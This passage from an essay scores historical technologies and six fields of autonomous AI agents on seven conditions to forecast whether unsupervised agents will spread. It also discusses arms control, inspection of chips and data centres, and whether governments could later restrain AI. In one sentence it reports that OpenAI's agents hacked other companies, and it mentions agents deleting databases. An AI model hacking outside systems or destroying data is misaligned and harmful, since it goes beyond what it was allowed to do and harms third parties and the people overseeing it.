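Bostrom's conjecture gives no dates, and he adds that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it. Engineers could build a highly autonomous agent in 2030, and hardly anyone might run one for the next fifty years. That outcome would fit both his conjecture and the view of sceptics who expect such agents to stay rare.

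In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed a theory that covers whether a technology gets used as well as whether it gets built. He argued that a community can ignore a new technology as long as nobody else gains much from it. In his account, once another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the community has to adopt it or lose its resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe accepted the old argument that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

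One of Dafoe's examples is Britain's long reliance on small local power stations, which arguably suited its ideas about local democracy. The stations lasted until the Second World War, when their cost became excessive and the country moved towards a national grid. Dafoe thinks such cases explain why historians disagree about inevitability. Historians who study one invention closely find people arguing and making choices, but a study of several centuries shows that the choices which weakened a society didn't last.

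The theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any stalled technology as a choice not to build that competition hasn't yet overturned. It also works less well where rivals pose little threat, and Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among many states than when a few states held most of it. The study covers twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. It has more than 90,000 observations of adoption, but the concentration of power has only one value per year, so there are only 188 years to compare. Milner and Solstad say they don't explain why some technologies spread faster than others. Their result supports Dafoe on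 the general pace of adoption, but it can't predict whether a particular technology will stall.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collects counterexamples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember existing weapons better than abandoned plans. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

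Sometimes that assumption is correct. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft partly to their cost. He and Dafoe would probably disagree about electric cars, which were as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to taste, since buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Dafoe thinks people overstate how much such early choices matter, and that the technology that won was usually the more practical one. If petrol cars were better at the time, their success isn't evidence about restraint.

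Maas didn't expect restraint to be easy for AI, because he considered three conditions that have made it easier for other technologies weak or absent. Restraint has been easier when a technology needed years of work with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He was writing a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The public may be more hostile now, but developers have since found many profitable products.

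### Seven conditions

These theories and the histories of forced and stalled technologies suggest seven conditions that make a feasible technology more likely to spread:

- Gain kept: whoever decides can keep enough of the gain to cover the cost and the risk.
- Rivals pay: much of the gain comes at the expense of competitors.
- Holdouts lose: those who refuse the technology fall behind those who adopt it.
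- Hard to block: no government or company can easily see the work and stop it at a few points.
- Small steps: each improvement brings in money or helps its user before the next one is ready.
- Little blame: accidents are hard to notice, or people blame something else for them.
- No substitute: nothing else does the job nearly as well for the price.

Research on arms control is the best guide to what makes a technology hard to block. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists four conditions that help an agreement succeed: a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, a weapon that seems more horrible than useful, a way to check compliance, and a small number of states whose consent is necessary. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman identified a problem with inspections, which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises. An inspector who confirms that an army lacks one weapon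 may also learn which others it has, and a state may prefer an arms race to revealing them. Agreements therefore work best for technologies that are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear power. International controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor.

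The evidence about blame is less clear. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and that opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. These events may have caused the opposition, or only given existing opponents a memorable example.

An older substitute can slow a new technology politically as well as commercially, because the companies that sell the substitute have a reason to lobby against the technology. According to Milner and Solstad, the economists Comin and Hobijn estimated that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

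### How the past cases score

In the table, 2 means a condition clearly held, 1 means it partly held, and 0 means it did not hold. The scores are rough judgements. Nuclear power appears twice because France and the United States had much the same technology but opposite results.

| Case | Gain kept | Rivals pay | Holdouts lose | Hard to block | Small steps | Little blame | No substitute | Total |
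|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Spread** | | | | | | | | |
| High-frequency trading | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Hybrid maize | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Terminal guidance for drones | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Automatic elevators after 1950 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Nuclear power in France | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Stalled** | | | | | | | | |
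| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Supersonic airliners | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar geoengineering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nuclear power in the US | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Single-pilot airliners | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average, spread** | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
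| **Average, stalled** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Only the first condition, gain kept, completely separates the technologies that spread from those that stalled. Every technology that spread scores 2, and none that stalled scores more than 1. This result is not very surprising, because it comes close to saying that people build what benefits them, but it helps identify whose gain matters. For example, challenge trials could have saved many lives, but the review boards whose approval they needed had little to gain from giving it.

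The third condition, that holdouts lose, identifies the cases in which competition forced adoption. Speed traders, maize farmers and armies all risked falling behind, but nobody in the six stalled cases faced that risk. Elevator owners and the French government didn't face it either and still went ahead, so a technology can spread without competitive pressure.

Whether a technology gives its users an advantage over rivals makes surprisingly little difference to whether it gets built. A gun was as useful against an enemy in 1700 as in 1575, but by 1700 Japan's rulers had no serious enemy. The advantage seems to matter only if some rival is in a position to use the technology, as Dafoe's theory predicts.

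All the stalled technologies were easy to block, but so were two that spread. Stock exchanges could have ended the race for faster trading, and the French government could have refused to build reactors, but neither wanted to. An easily blocked technology therefore stalls only if someone with the power to block it wants to.

The last three conditions usually predict whether a technology gets built, but there are exceptions. Aircraft makers can sell cockpit automation one piece at a time, yet airliners still have two pilots. Elevator operators did their job well, but automatic elevators replaced them because the machines were cheaper.

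### How AI agents score in six fields

The next table scores agents that work without anyone approving their steps. A supervised agent or a tool AI counts as a possible substitute. In warfare the agent is a weapon that chooses its own targets, and in aviation it is a pilotless passenger jet.

| Field | Gain kept | Rivals pay | Holdouts lose | Hard to block | Small steps | Little blame | No substitute | Total |
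|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Software work | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Warfare | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Shopping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Aviation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

AI research has the highest total. A developer whose agents do good research gets a better model (2) and can take customers from its competitors (2). If it holds back, those competitors may overtake it (2). Inspectors could find the data centers needed for the largest training runs, but AI Impacts points out that a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine (1). Developers can sell better coding agents along the way (2). They can keep small accidents quiet, but not one like OpenAI's in July, when its agents hacked other companies (1). People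 could keep choosing the experiments and checking the results, but they would increasingly slow the work down (1).

In software work, a firm keeps what it saves on programmers' time (2). Finishing a product sooner may win some customers from rivals (1), and a firm that reviews every change may slowly fall behind them (1), but most of the saving would be worth having even without competition. Anyone with access to a capable model can write the loop that turns it into an agent (2), and each increase in how long an agent can work reliably is worth paying for (2). Tests catch many errors before customers see them, though some failures, such as a deleted database, are obvious (1). Supervised agents do much of the same work, but more slowly (1).

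An army that used weapons able to choose their own targets would keep the benefit for itself (2), at its enemy's expense (2). Ukraine has so far lost little by having a person decide on each strike (1), because terminal guidance is a good substitute (0). Armies can automate one stage of an attack at a time (2). If a weapon that chooses its own targets killed civilians, there could be an outcry, but investigators might struggle to tell whether a person or a program had chosen the target (1).

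These weapons are also hard to block (2). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares military AI with biological weapons, whose treaty is notoriously hard to verify, and argues that AI is probably even harder to verify. Software is intangible and changes quickly, and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart.

Shopping agents save most people a little time, and they would pay a few dollars a month for that (1). One customer's agent rarely harms other customers (0), and people who do their own shopping don't fall behind (0). Amazon can block outside agents from its site but can't stop other shops from admitting them (1). Companies can start with simple features, such as reordering coffee when the price falls (2). A wrong order annoys the buyer, who can usually return it (1). An agent that asks before it pays is nearly as convenient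 as one that doesn't (0).

A hospital that let an agent diagnose and prescribe alone would save doctors' time but might have to pay for the agent's mistakes (1). Its gains would not come mainly from other hospitals' losses (0), and hospitals that kept doctors in charge would be in little danger (0). Regulators can withhold permission (0), and a patient's death would attract attention and blame (0). Companies already sell AI for smaller jobs such as transcribing notes (2). A doctor who consults an AI is a good substitute for the autonomous agent, except where there are too few doctors (1).

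An airline would save more by removing both pilots than by removing one, but a single crash could wipe out the savings (1). Lower fares might attract passengers from other airlines (1), but no airline can gain that advantage by removing pilots because the same crew rules apply to all of them (0), and regulators can easily see who is in the cockpit (0). Manufacturers can sell automatic systems for jets that still have pilots (2). A crash would be widely reported (0), and two human pilots already make flying very safe (0).

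If gain kept is the best guide, unsupervised agents should spread in AI research, software and perhaps warfare, while people keep approving the important steps in the other three fields. Not all of these unsupervised agents would be highly autonomous. A drone that picks a target acts alone for minutes and has one job, while an automated researcher might have to read papers, write code, plan experiments and manage computers for weeks. A highly autonomous agent is therefore most likely to appear first in AI research.

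### How much can eleven cases show?

Luck alone probably didn't produce the pattern. If the five high scores for gain kept were assigned at random among the eleven cases, there would be a 1 in 462 chance of all five going to the technologies that spread. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* asks what someone in 1978 would have thought if told that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. They would probably have guessed that something terrible was about to happen. A person scoring American nuclear power in 1978 might well have given it several more points.

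The cases are also memorable ones, and nobody knows how many technologies people have abandoned without leaving a record. Five of the eleven technologies in the table spread, or 45%. If there were three more that historians never heard about for each of the six that stalled, the share would fall to 5 out of 29, or 17%. The missing cases would be a bigger problem if many of them had paid their makers well and still failed to spread, because then even the first condition would be a poor predictor.

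Even taken at face value, the record supports only moderate confidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. With five successes in five trials, the next technology with a full score for gain kept has a (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, chance of spreading. With no successes in six, the chance for one without a full score is (0 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 13%. Both estimates should be somewhat closer to 50%, because the cases were neither chosen at random nor scored blind.

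Nuclear weapons are a useful test of the conditions because they played no part in choosing them. They give a state a large advantage over its rivals, and a state without them could lose a war. But inspectors can look for enriched uranium, a half-finished bomb is useless, and an ally's protection can be a substitute. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated to keep the technology from spreading. Most nuclear weapons programmes ended without a bomb, which fits the pattern and suggests that a few good control points can outweigh strong rivalry.

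On a smaller scale, Eisikovits (2024) points out in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that smartphones in schools also seemed inevitable until American school districts began to ban them out of concern for pupils' attention and mental health. A pupil who gave up their phone alone would have missed out on what friends were doing, but a district could decide for all its pupils at once and was at little disadvantage to districts that still allowed phones. Eisikovits also warns that companies selling AI profit when people believe it is inevitable, which is a good reason to look for evidence beyond their forecasts.

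### Changing a score or two

The first condition predicts every case correctly, but only because of a debatable score. American power companies began building many reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, so they must have expected to profit, and a score of 2 for gain kept, instead of 1, would be reasonable. France and the United States would then have the same score but opposite outcomes, and the difference would be explained by whether the authorities wanted the plants.

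High-frequency trading's score for holdouts is also debatable, because slow firms that post offers can survive. If the score were 0 instead of 1, one of the three cases in which competition forced the outcome would no longer fit.

The forecast for shopping agents is the easiest of the agent forecasts to overturn. If a shopping agent reliably cut a family's bills by $50 a month, its score for gain kept would rise to 2. Shopping would then have the same total as automatic elevators and join the technologies that spread. Software could move the other way if unreviewed errors cost firms as much as the agents saved them. Its score for gain kept would then fall to 0, although its total would still be 8.

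The forecast for AI research is harder to change. Suppose all the leading developers agreed to slow down, and inspectors could see every large training run. Developers that held back would not fall behind, and the work would be easy to block, so the total would drop from 11 to 8. But each developer would still gain from an automated researcher, just as the French government gained from reactors even though no rival forced it to build them. The agreement would therefore need heavy penalties.

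Governments may find it hard to reach such an agreement for AI, because both military and commercial competition drive the technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier subjects of arms control on eight dimensions, notes that nuclear weapons have little economic value. AI is valuable to both armies and companies, so an agreement that ended only one kind of competition would leave the other in place. The paper's comparison also rests on its author's judgement, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the tables here.

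### Signs to watch for

Governments' ability to block AI development could change faster than the other conditions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what it would take for governments to restrain AI later if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Today a few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the computing power. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

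Running a model takes only a few chips, and the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Better methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Estimates of the reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 1,000 chips would be enough to train it in the same time after about four years of progress at the slower rate, or little more than one year at the faster rate. Inspectors could easily miss a cluster of 1,000 chips.

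The forecast for AI research would therefore rise if chips were widely smuggled, chipmaking spread to many countries, or training succeeded across many small sites. It would fall if states tracked chips and inspected each other's data centers. Barnett thinks a state that refused inspections could later allow them, but that the release of an autonomous AI model would be almost impossible to undo.

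Other signs are specific to one field:

| Field | Forecast | What would make unsupervised agents more likely | What would make them less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Developers build highly autonomous agents for their own use. | A leading developer lets agents choose research projects and stops reviewing their plans. | Leading developers slow down together, and outsiders can verify it. |
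| Software work | Agents work unsupervised for longer, first on well-specified tasks. | Experienced users reject far fewer than two in five of the plans an agent presents. | Firms bring back human approval after costly failures, or insurers require it. |
| Warfare | People choose most targets until doing so starts to lose battles. | An army gains ground with weapons that choose their own targets. | Rival armies accept limits that inspectors can check. |
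| Shopping | Most agents ask before they pay. | The most common spending limit people would set rises well above $0. | Large shops keep outside agents away, or fraud becomes common. |
| Medicine | Doctors approve diagnoses and prescriptions. | Regulators let an AI prescribe alone, and health insurers pay for it. | A death that investigators trace to an AI leads to stricter rules. |
| Aviation | Airliners keep two pilots for at least ten years. | A regulator lets one pilot fly alone during the cruise. | Automatic systems cause accidents on jets with two pilots. |
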